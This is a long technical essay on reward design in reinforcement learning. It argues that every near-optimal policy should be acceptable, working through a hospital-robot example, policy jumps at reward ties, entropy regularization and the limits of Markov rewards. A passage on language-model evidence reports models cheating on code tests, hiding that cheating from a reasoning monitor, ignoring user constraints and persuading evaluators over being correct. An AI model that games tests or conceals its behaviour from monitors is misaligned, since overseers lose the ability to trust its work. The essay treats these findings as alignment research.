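# Specifying objectives so that every near-optimal policy is acceptable

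## Rewards, policies and the near-optimal set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a designer describes a task by assigning a numerical reward to each action an agent can take in each situation. An algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. The designer chooses the rewards hoping that any behaviour that scores well will also be what the user had in mind. Researchers call it reward hacking when the agent scores well by doing something nobody asked for.

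Theorists usually judge an objective by the behaviour that scores best under it. Real agents seldom find the exact best, so a stricter standard requires all behaviour that scores within a fixed tolerance of the best to be acceptable. Stating this standard precisely takes a few definitions from the theory of sequential decisions.

### States, actions and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward function r, transition probabilities P and a starting distribution p₀. For a robot that carries medicines through a hospital, a state records where the robot is and whether it still has its load. An action is a move to the next junction, and the transition probabilities cover uncertain events such as whether a lift arrives. "Markov" means that the current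 state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. If the past matters, for example because the battery drains, the designer has to include the battery level in the state.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The rule may depend on the whole history of the run. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and a deterministic policy never randomizes. Grand-Clément proves that in a finite process with discounting, some stationary and deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Near-optimal policies may still randomize and depend on the history.

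### Return and occupancy

The score of a policy is its return, the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Here r_t is the reward the agent collects at step t, and the expectation averages over randomness in both the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

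As a function of the policy, the return is awkward. Changing what the robot does at one junction changes how often it reaches the others, so the action probabilities multiply together. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = d_0(s,a) + \gamma\, d_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 d_2(s,a) + \cdots,$$

where d_t(s,a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. In words, the measure is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. The return is then frequency times reward, added up:

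$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

This is linear in μ, and much of what follows depends on this linearity. The entries of μ sum to 1/(1−γ). Some papers, including *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), multiply them by 1−γ so that they form a probability distribution.

Not every table of frequencies is possible, because a robot can only leave a room that it has entered or started in. The flow constraint expresses this for every state s′:

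$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

These equations, together with the condition that no entry is negative, define a polytope (a solid with flat faces) whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Finding the best policy then becomes a linear program that maximizes the reward-weighted sum of the entries over that polytope (Liu and Li, 2026, *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*).

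Dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s recovers the policy from the frequencies, but only where that total is above zero. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* that in states a policy never reaches, any choice of action gives the same occupancy measure. No reward function can therefore give different returns to two policies that differ only in rooms the robot never enters, unless the starting distribution or the environment changes.

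### Near-optimal policies

Write J* for the best return that any policy can reach. A policy is ε-optimal when it falls short of J* by at most ε, and the near-optimal set collects all such policies:

$$\Pi_{\varepsilon}(r) = \{\pi : J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\}.$$

In terms of occupancy, the near-optimal set is the slice of the polytope where the weighted sum is at least J* − ε. At ε = 0, the slice shrinks to a single corner, or to an edge or face if several deterministic policies tie. At any positive ε, it has thickness and contains mixtures of the best policy with almost any other policy, provided the other policy has a small enough weight.

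Definitions of near-optimality differ in how they treat the starting state. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) requires a shortfall of at most ε from every starting state. The formula above averages over the starting distribution, so it also admits a policy that does well on its usual rounds but badly from a room where it rarely starts. A guarantee that covers only the smaller set of policies that are near-optimal from every state does not cover that policy, so anyone comparing two guarantees has to check which definition each one uses.

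### The goal

Let the acceptable set, Π_acc, contain the policies that the designer is willing to see in operation, judged apart from their reward. The goal is an inclusion:

$$\Pi_{\varepsilon}(r) \subseteq \Pi_{\text{acc}}.$$

The near-optimal set contains every policy within ε of the best. The objective fails if even one of these policies is unacceptable, however odd or unlikely it looks.

The same condition appears in two largely unrelated literatures. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) impose it as a constraint while looking for the smallest change to an existing reward function. They consider only deterministic policies, and count a policy as admissible if it takes permitted actions in every state it visits. They also assume that the agent picks the worst of the near-optimal policies.

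Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study near-optimal policies from an AI safety perspective, focusing on shutdown. They call a decision process (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy reaches a set of safe states, such as having shut down, within N expected steps. They use near-optimality to model a highly capable agent, but they think near-optimal agents for real-world goals are extremely unlikely ever to exist. They suggest the model may fit closed settings such as chess.

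To illustrate the inclusion, suppose the hospital robot has four plans for getting medicines from the pharmacy to a ward. One is a shortcut through the operating area, which saves distance but loses a little time at the doors. The hospital does not want a robot in that area at all, but the reward function covers speed of delivery and not sterility.

| Plan | Return | Shortfall from best | Acceptable? | Within ε = 0.5? |
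|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10.0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Shortcut through the operating area | 9.9 | 0.1 | no | yes |
| Back corridor | 9.0 | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Staying put | 0 | 10.0 | yes (harmless, if useless) | no |

The best plan is acceptable, but at ε = 0.5 the near-optimal set also contains the unacceptable shortcut, so the objective fails. The set also leaves out the back corridor, which the hospital would have accepted.

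Cutting the tolerance to 0.05 still leaves some policies that use the shortcut, even though the shortcut's return is 0.1 below the optimum. A robot that takes the shortcut with probability q and otherwise uses the main corridor loses only 0.1q, so the cut removes only those that take the shortcut more than half the time. A policy that flips a fair coin between the two routes has a return of 9.95 and is still within tolerance. At any positive tolerance ε, some near-optimal policies sometimes take the shortcut. The designer has to decide whether the acceptable set includes policies with a small q before anyone can check that every near-optimal policy is acceptable.

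### Three weaker goals

Designers often settle for a weaker condition than the inclusion, sometimes without noticing. Most commonly, they require only that the best policy be acceptable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes reward design this way, as choosing rewards so that the optimal policy they induce is the desired one. The robot's objective meets this condition, but we can't infer from this whether the plan that scores 9.9 is acceptable.

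The requirement that some near-optimal policy be acceptable is even weaker. It amounts to assuming that the agent will choose in the designer's favour whenever it has a choice. Wu and colleagues separate the two readings for exact ties. The optimistic value of a reward design is what the designer gets if the agent breaks ties helpfully, and the pessimistic value is what the designer gets if it breaks them as badly as possible.

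In one example, an agent in a small grid can take a route with a reward of 3 or a route with a reward of 2. The designer can add up to 1 unit of reward to the second route, and gains 1 if the agent takes it. Adding the full unit makes the two routes equally rewarding, so the agent could take either one. The optimistic value is therefore 1 and the pessimistic value is 0. If the designer adds less than the full unit, the agent takes the first route, so no permitted design has a pessimistic value above 0.

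A designer may also require only that near-optimal behaviour be acceptable on average. Computing an average requires a probability distribution over policies, which the reward function does not define. Wu and colleagues use quantal response, a standard model from economics in which an agent picks worse options with exponentially smaller probability. The robot would choose each of its four plans with probability proportional to exp(return/τ), where a larger τ means a sloppier agent. At τ = 0.1, it takes the main corridor on about 73% of trips and the shortcut on about 27%. Choosing uniformly between the two plans within tolerance would make each figure 50%. Either distribution might pass a test on average lateness or average complaints, but the robot would still keep driving through the operating area.

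If every near-optimal policy is acceptable, then the best policy is acceptable. If the best policy is acceptable, then at least one near-optimal policy is acceptable. Neither converse holds.

### How an agent ends up near the optimum

Wu and colleagues list three ways an agent's behaviour departs from what a reward designer predicts, and each can put the robot in the operating area.

Imperfect search is the most familiar reason an agent ends up with a near-optimal policy instead of an optimal one. Planning algorithms have stopping rules, and are often used because they can stop early. Value iteration, a basic method for solving Markov decision processes, keeps an estimate of the best return available from each state and improves it in repeated sweeps. In the variant that Feinberg and He analyse, the sweeps end once the latest changes are nearly uniform across states, and the resulting policy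 is guaranteed to be ε-optimal. For the robot at ε = 0.5, the main corridor and the shortcut both meet that guarantee. A satisficer, an agent built to take any option above a threshold, stops short of the optimum by design.

If the designer rounds returns to whole numbers, the main corridor and the shortcut tie at 10. An agent that optimizes perfectly may then take either, so even setting ε = 0 does not rule out the shortcut.

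The agent may also optimize perfectly for a reward that is slightly wrong, because it learned the reward from examples or perceives it through noisy sensors. Since return is linear in the reward, if the agent's reward differs from the written one by at most η for every state and action, no policy's return shifts by more than η/(1−γ). The error can raise the return of the agent's chosen policy by that much and lower the return of the optimal policy by the same amount, so the chosen policy is within 2η/(1−γ) of optimal under the written reward. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 2.0, twenty times the gap between the main corridor and the shortcut. This bound is a worst case, but the robot will switch from the main corridor to the shortcut if the error favours the shortcut by more than 0.1 in return.

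All three routes end in a shortfall of return, so a single tolerance can cover them. But it cannot cover an agent that has learned a different goal, because such an agent may not be near-optimal for the written reward, and then the inclusion does not apply to it. Gunter and colleagues note that their model leaves this problem open.

### The scale of the tolerance

A tolerance of 0.5 can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. Grand-Clément remarks that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. But multiplication can change the near-optimal set at a fixed ε. Multiplying the robot's rewards by ten makes the four returns 100, 99, 90 and 0. Always taking the shortcut then falls 1.0 short of the optimum, so it drops out of the near-optimal set at ε = 0.5. Dividing the original rewards by ten instead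 brings the back corridor into the set. Multiplying by ten doesn't make the hospital any safer, because the robot still has the same options, ranked in the same order.

Larger rewards do increase the work needed to meet the same ε. If γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5, the initial estimates are zero and the best immediate reward varies by 1 between states, Feinberg and He's formula gives an upper bound of 528 sweeps of value iteration. With rewards ten times as large, the bound is 757. A designer who scales up the reward without increasing the agent's computing budget can expect the shortfall to grow with the reward.

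At the other extreme, a large enough tolerance makes the near-optimal set useless. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures returns per time step and shows that every policy is ε-optimal once ε equals the full range of the rewards. For the robot, the near-optimal set at ε = 10 includes staying put. It is therefore safer to state the tolerance as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns, which makes the robot's 0.5 a tolerance of 5%. Published definitions measure the tolerance either in total return or per time step, and at γ = 0.99 a tolerance of 0.5 in total return is only 0.005 per time step.

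## Why it is not enough that the best policy is acceptable

A designer who checks only the best policy is relying on that policy to stay the best. But engineers often change rewards by retraining a learned reward model on new ratings, adjusting a penalty or replacing a sensor. A small change to the reward changes the best return only slightly, but it can make a completely different policy the best.

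### The best return changes smoothly

Suppose no entry of the reward function changes by more than η. As noted earlier, the return of any fixed policy then moves by at most η/(1−γ). The best return obeys the same limit. If the best policy scored 10 before the change and no return moves by more than 1, that policy still scores at least 9, so the new best return is at least 9. No policy scored above 10 before, so none scores above 11 now. In general,

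$$|J^*(r) - J^*(r')| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}|r(s,a)-r'(s,a)|.$$

The best return is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. That multiple is 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves the same bound for each single decision. Let Q\*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

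$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

Changing the rewards by at most η changes the first term by at most η. Let D be the largest resulting change in Q\* over all states and actions. Taking a maximum cannot amplify a change, so the second term changes by at most γD. So D ≤ η + γD, which rearranges to D ≤ η/(1−γ).

Each corner of the polytope of occupancy measures corresponds to a deterministic policy, whose return is linear in the reward. The best return is the maximum of these linear functions, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. The best return is continuous across a crease, but a different policy attains it on each side.

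### The best policy can jump

In the hospital example, the main corridor returns 10.0 and the forbidden shortcut through the operating area returns 9.9. If we add a bonus t to the shortcut's return and raise t from 0 to 0.2, the best return stays at 10.0 until t = 0.1, then rises to 10.1. The main corridor is the best plan when t is below 0.1, the shortcut is best when t is above 0.1, and the two tie at exactly 0.1. The robot's chance of entering the operating area therefore goes from 0 to 1 while the best return rises by only 0.1.

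Claude Berge's 1959 maximum theorem shows that, under mild conditions, the best value varies continuously with the objective and the set of best choices is upper hemicontinuous. This means that if an action is optimal for every reward in a sequence approaching r, it is also optimal for r. An action clearly worse than the best under r therefore can't become optimal after a tiny change to r.

The theorem does not guarantee the reverse property, lower hemicontinuity, which means that every action optimal under r is close to some optimal action for nearby rewards. At t = 0.1 both routes are optimal, but at t = 0.1001 the main corridor no longer is. As Xu puts it, the optimal set can abruptly shrink, and a policy that relied on one of the lost actions has to choose a different one.

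Xu also proves that if every state has a unique best action, for r and for all rewards near it, then the best policy varies continuously around r. With finitely many actions, a policy cannot vary gradually between them, so continuity means that the best action in each state stays the same until the reward changes by a certain amount. That amount depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions, which a check of the best policy alone does not measure.

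At an exact tie, no change is too small. Xu shows this with a construction that starts from a state s₀ where actions a₁ and a₂ are both optimal:

1. Raise the value of a₂ at s₀ by a small amount δ and leave the other tied actions alone. Call the new table of values Q′.
2. Run the Bellman equation backwards, setting r′(s,a) = Q′(s,a) − γ E[max Q′(s′,a′)]. Q′ is then exactly the table of optimal values for the reward r′.
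3. Compare the rewards. The first term has changed by at most δ and the second by at most γδ, so r′ differs from r by at most (1+γ)δ.

However small δ is, a₂ is now the only best action at s₀. An agent that used to pick a₁ switches to a₂. An agent that randomizes evenly over m tied actions moves (m−1)/m of its probability to a₂, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten. The same construction works for any of the tied actions, so if one of them is unacceptable, an arbitrarily small error can make it the only best action.

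### Exact ties are rare, but near-ties suffice

One could object that exact ties are rare. In a finite decision process, the rewards that make two policies with different occupancy measures tie exactly form a hyperplane, and a reward drawn at random almost never lands on it. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) make a similar point about practice in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. They train agents to adapt to new rewards without further training, which works best if similar rewards have similar optimal policies. They accept that a small change in the reward can abruptly switch the optimal policy, but describe the relationship as piecewise continuous with sparse breaks. They write that counterexamples can be contrived, but that they do not see them in practice.

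But designers don't choose rewards at random. Many language models train on rewards that are 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Xu points out that such a reward scores every line of reasoning that reaches the right answer the same, so at many points several possible next words have exactly the same value.

More importantly, a near-tie can cause the same problem as an exact tie once the reward contains errors. The robot's objective has no tie, but if errors lower the main corridor's return by 0.05 and raise the shortcut's by 0.05, both plans score 9.95. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.0005 per step can add up to 0.05 in return. The breaks may be as sparse as Ingebrand and colleagues suggest, but the robot's safety depends on how close its reward is to the nearest break.

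Some evidence suggests that near-ties are common in trained agents. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of each action with a neural network and usually taking the action with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single learning update changed the top-ranked action in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners surveyed for the paper had estimated how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the top-ranked action in about 5% of states.

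Most of the switches were between actions with different effects. Switching fell substantially under a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the rest. The researchers think the most likely cause of the switching is deep learning with noisy updates, because replacing the network with a linear model greatly reduced it. The reward function never changed, so the experiment does not test reward error directly. But an agent that ranks actions by estimated value responds to a wrong estimate just as it would to a wrong reward, and in these games small errors in the estimates were often enough to change its choice.

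### What the language-model evidence supports

Xu applies the theory to language models through one set of new experiments and several reinterpretations of published results. The new experiments involved training a vision-language model built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The training prompts came in three classes (safety, human values and general requests), and a separate reward model scored each class.

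Model 1 was the baseline. Model 2 used the same prompts in the same proportions but a slightly modified safety reward model. Model 3 used the original reward models, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to label as unsafe or normal. Both changes shifted performance markedly on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data.

These results fit the theory but don't isolate its mechanism. Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but doesn't give its size, so readers can't compare it with the resulting change in behaviour. The comparison also uses only one model per condition, and training runs can differ even when the reward is the same. Xu did get comparable final performance with a second training framework, which is mildly reassuring. The effect of removing prompts is even harder to interpret, because it changes what the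 model trains on as well as how it weighs the rewards.

The reinterpretations are weaker evidence still:

- **Cheating on code tests.** OpenAI trained its o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that could not detect tampering with the tests, and attempts to cheat rose to nearly 80%. In a follow-up experiment, researchers penalized a model whenever a monitor spotted cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more tasks honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.
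- **Ignoring instructions.** Fu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its share of correct maths answers from 13.6% to 28.4%. The share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.
- **Persuading evaluators.** Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised a model's score with human evaluators by 9.4 points, while its score for actual correctness fell by 1.8.

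Xu interprets the hidden cheating and the gain in persuasiveness as jumps between distant policies with similar rewards. Nobody measured whether the old and new behaviours had nearly equal rewards before the change. A simpler explanation, which Xu's paper also covers, is that the reward left something out, so the best policy was itself unacceptable. Under a weak grader, tampering with a test scores higher than failing it honestly, so the cheating can be explained without a near-tie.

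Xu's example of a helpful tie-breaker has a similar problem. Aggarwal and Welleck taught a model to write reasoning of a requested length by deducting 0.0003 from the reward for every token (roughly, a word or part of one) above or below the target. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens therefore reduces the reward by 0.3, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The theorem about ties is proved, but its role in these failures is a hypothesis, and Xu acknowledges that the work has no systematic empirical validation. A proper test would measure the gap in reward between two behaviours, change the reward by a known fraction of that gap, and repeat each training run several times.

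### Smoothing the choice with entropy

Xu also proves that a common training technique removes the jumps. Entropy regularization pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. At each step it adds α times the entropy of the policy, a measure that is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it chooses uniformly. The optimal policy is then unique and has a softmax form:

$$\pi_\alpha(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q_\alpha(s,b)/\alpha)},$$

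where Q_α includes the future entropy bonuses. This is the quantal response formula again, with α in place of τ.

The proof has two steps. The regularized values satisfy a modified Bellman equation, and the earlier argument shows that a reward change of at most η moves them by at most η/(1−γ). The softmax function then turns a change of x in the values into a shift of at most x/(2α) in probability. In any state, the total probability that moves between actions is therefore at most

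$$\frac{\eta}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

So a small enough change in reward can only cause a small change in behaviour. The drawback is that the agent keeps choosing inferior actions even when the reward is exactly right. The table treats the robot's decision as a single choice among four plans. The errors in the third column lower the main corridor's return by 0.06 and raise the shortcut's by 0.06, which makes the shortcut's return slightly higher.

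| α | Shortcut use, correct reward | Shortcut use, with errors | Average return lost, correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 88% | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 55% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 30% | 31% | 1.4 |

With a small α, the robot behaves well under the correct reward, but its behaviour still changes almost completely when the reward contains the errors. At α = 10, the errors barely change its behaviour, but it drives through the operating area on 30% of trips and stays put on 11%. No row of the table gives acceptable behaviour both with and without the errors. Entropy regularization makes behaviour stable under reward error, but it doesn't ensure that the behaviour is acceptable.

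The lost return can also grow with the number of decisions. *EPO* (2025), which proposes a method for training language-model agents, gives a bound on the return lost to regularization. The bound's main entropy term is at most α times the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. With α = 0.001, 1,000 steps and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that term can be as large as 11.5. If a correct answer earns 1, the bound then guarantees nothing, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

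Language-model training more often uses a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. This too gives a softmax policy and avoids the tie-breaking problems of a hard argmax, as *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) notes in its theoretical appendix. It also ensures that the trained policy never takes an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability. If a robot's reference policy never enters the operating area, neither will its trained policy. This helps language models little, because they give almost every token some probability. The penalty is also often small. Its weight was 0.001 in Xu's experiments, so by the same softmax argument, a change of only 0.002 in the values can make the stability bound useless.

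### How large the tolerance must be

Instead of trying to stop the policy from moving, a designer can work out how far it can move in return and require everything within that distance to be acceptable. Let r be the intended reward and r̂ the reward as the agent perceives it, with the two differing by at most η for any state and action. The agent's search is imperfect, so its policy π is only κ-optimal for r̂. Let π\* be the best policy under r. Its advantage over π splits into three parts:

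$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) = \underbrace{J_r(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)}_{\le\ \eta/(1-\gamma)} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - J_{\hat r}(\pi)}_{\le\ \kappa} + \underbrace{J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_r(\pi)}_{\le\ \eta/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The outer parts compare the two rewards for a fixed policy. The middle part compares two policies under the perceived reward, where nothing beats π by more than κ. Adding them up gives the tolerance:

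$$\varepsilon = \kappa + \frac{2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With κ = 0, this is the earlier bound for an agent that perfectly optimizes a slightly wrong reward. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) uses the same decomposition for an agent that plans perfectly with an estimated model of its environment. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) splits the allowed loss in a similar way for a family of rewards. It guarantees a loss of at most ε/2 on a finite grid of rewards, then uses the remaining ε/2 to cover the rewards between grid points.

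If every policy within this ε of the best under r is acceptable, the designer has accounted for both imperfect search (κ) and reward error (η). Policies tied for best need no separate treatment, because they are in the near-optimal set at any tolerance. The return lost to entropy regularization counts toward κ, so it is covered too.

The rule also holds well beyond decision processes. *Stability and Error Analysis for Optimization and Generalized Equations* (Royset, 2019) proves a general version for minimization problems, including nonconvex ones. It shows that near-optimal solutions of an approximate problem lie close to solutions of the true problem whose shortfall is barely more than the original tolerance plus twice the error. A positive tolerance also keeps the set of near-optimal solutions from jumping. *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization*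 (Chan and Mar, 2015) shows that for linear problems with uncertain data, the ε-optimal set moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the uncertainty, but it proves only a form of upper semicontinuity for the exact optimal set. In a theorem the paper draws on, the multiple is 1 + 4r/ε, where r reflects the size of the region containing the solutions, so the multiple grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

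The rule can be too cautious when two policies take many of the same steps. If both take a step equally often, an error on that step changes both returns by the same amount and cancels out. The term 2η/(1−γ) can therefore be replaced by η times the total absolute difference between the two occupancy measures. If the policies differ in only a tenth of their discounted steps, an error of 0.01 at γ = 0.99 can change the difference between their returns by up to 0.2, rather than 2.0.

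In another respect, the rule is too lenient, because it assumes the agent knows how its environment behaves. The simulation lemma, a standard result restated in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), adds a term for errors in the transition probabilities. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a total error of 0.001 in each next-state distribution can shift a policy's return by about 5. Counting this shift twice adds about 10 to the tolerance, a tenth of the highest possible return. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), the lemma can greatly overstate the damage from larger errors, particularly once the transition error exceeds 1−γ.

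The hardest number to obtain is η, because it has to be the largest error anywhere, not an average. Suppose a learned reward model is wrong by 5 in the operating area and exact everywhere else. If one test step in a thousand takes place in the operating area, the average error is only 0.005, but the robot will head for that area, where the model is badly wrong. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of failure mainly to a shift in the situations the agent meets once it starts optimizing. It proves that a low enough average test error guarantees a small loss of return. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which the resulting policy can still lose a lot of return. Similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from a reference policy.

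The robot's near-optimal set excludes the policy that always takes the shortcut only if κ + 2η/(1−γ) is below 0.1. At γ = 0.99, a planner with κ = 0.04 and a reward accurate to 0.00025 per step would give ε = 0.09. The set would then still contain a policy that takes the shortcut on 90% of trips.

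## Defining the acceptable policies and testing whether a reward can select them

The tolerance sets how close to optimal a policy must be to count as near-optimal. The designer also has to define the acceptable policies precisely enough that someone could check any given policy against the definition. Until then, it doesn't make sense to ask whether some reward function makes every near-optimal policy acceptable.

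### Three ways to write down an acceptable set

The simplest way to define the acceptable policies is to list them. For the hospital robot, the list would contain taking the main corridor, taking the back corridor and staying put. A list works for a handful of plans, but a process with 10 states and 3 actions in each already has 59,049 deterministic policies and infinitely many randomized ones.

A limit on the probability of a bad event covers both kinds. The hospital might accept any policy that enters the operating area on at most 1% of trips. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses PCTL, a logic for statements about the probability that something eventually happens or always holds. Once the policy is fixed, the decision process becomes a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make, so the probability can be calculated.

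Such a limit can also be expressed in terms of the occupancy measure. If the state includes a flag that marks the robot's first entry into the operating area, the expected discounted number of first entries is linear in occupancy. But an entry at step t counts for only γ^t. At γ = 0.99, capping the discounted number at 0.0036 keeps the probability of an entry within the first 100 steps below 1%, but limits later entries much less strictly.

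The designer can also forbid certain actions in certain states, as Banihashem and colleagues do. Such a rule is short to write and easy to check. But if the agent may randomize, the rule has to allow forbidden actions with some small probability, because at any positive tolerance some near-optimal policies occasionally take them.

### Sets that no reward can single out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a reward-maximizing agent, Bob. One kind of task they study is a set of acceptable policies, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies. Alice has to convey it through a Markov reward, meaning one that depends on the current step but not on the earlier history. She can succeed in either of two senses:

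- **Equal version.** Every acceptable policy has the best return, and every other policy has a lower one.
- **Range version.** The acceptable policies may differ in return, as long as each is within some ε of the best and every unacceptable policy scores below all of them.

Suppose a robot alternates between wards A and B all night, starting in A. In each ward it either charges its battery or stays on call, and the hospital wants it to charge in exactly one of the two. The return of any policy is what it collects in A plus what it collects in B, so whatever the rewards are,

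$$J(\text{A only}) + J(\text{B only}) = J(\text{both}) + J(\text{neither}).$$

If both acceptable policies scored above both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward expresses this task in either sense. The task is a version of Abel and colleagues' main counterexample, which they compare to the logical function XOR. They give "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another example.

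The two versions give different results if the hospital makes a weaker request, that the robot charge in *at least* one ward. No reward satisfies the equal version, because if "A only", "B only" and "both" tie, the equation forces "neither" to tie with them. A reward of 1 for each charge satisfies the range version. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 for "both", about 50.25 for "A only", about 49.75 for "B only" and 0 for "neither".

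This success does not carry over to randomized policies. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of the night to choose between "both" and "neither" has a return of 50, higher than "B only", but fails to charge on half of all nights.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) proves that a Markov reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference satisfies the four classical axioms of expected utility and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, putting the same step in front of two possible futures may weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it. The XOR task violates this axiom because charging in ward A reverses what the hospital wants in ward B.

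Abel and colleagues also give a more trivial counterexample, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that neither reaches. A designer can avoid this case by never accepting one policy and rejecting another with the same occupancy measure.

The 2021 paper proves only that some environments have inexpressible sets. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem to cover every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest expresses any non-empty set.

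### A linear program that finds the reward

For a given environment and list of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The equal version works as follows:

1. Collect the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable policy and every fringe policy. Each return is then a linear function of the unknown rewards.
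3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to fall short of it by at least some gap.
4. Choose the rewards that make the gap as large as possible. If the largest gap is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise, no reward expresses the set.

The rewards also need upper and lower bounds, because scaling them up would otherwise widen the gap without limit. For the range version, the program drops the equalities and compares each fringe policy with every acceptable one.

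The program can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the return ever falling. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a path of such changes from an acceptable policy would have to leave the acceptable set through the fringe. The fringe policy on that path would have a return at least as high as an acceptable policy's, which the constraints rule out, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimum must therefore pass through the fringe before it enters the acceptable set. The unacceptable policy's return is thus no higher than some fringe policy's, and so is lower than every acceptable policy's.

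The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of the list, which can be far longer than the rule that generates it. For example, a rule that permits two actions in each of 20 states admits over a million deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues also prove that a variant of the problem in which rewards can take only finitely many values is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it is unlikely.

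The reward also depends on the environment. The method extends to finding one reward that works in several known environments, but for some tasks no single reward works in all of them, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. A designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may therefore find no suitable reward.

Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible sets are by drawing 200 random sets of policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible. The range version succeeded clearly more often than the equal version, and success became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. The counterexamples are therefore not rare exceptions, but we can't tell from these results how often a real designer would run into one, because people don't choose acceptable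 policies at random. The researchers also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

A second experiment tested learning on a standard 4×3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, quickly matched one of them under the computed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended up slightly further from the acceptable policies. This is expected because the computed reward was derived from those policies.

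### Conditions for an exact match

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a condition for a set of policies to be exactly the set of optimal policies for some reward. It must be possible to choose at least one permitted action for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that use only permitted actions.

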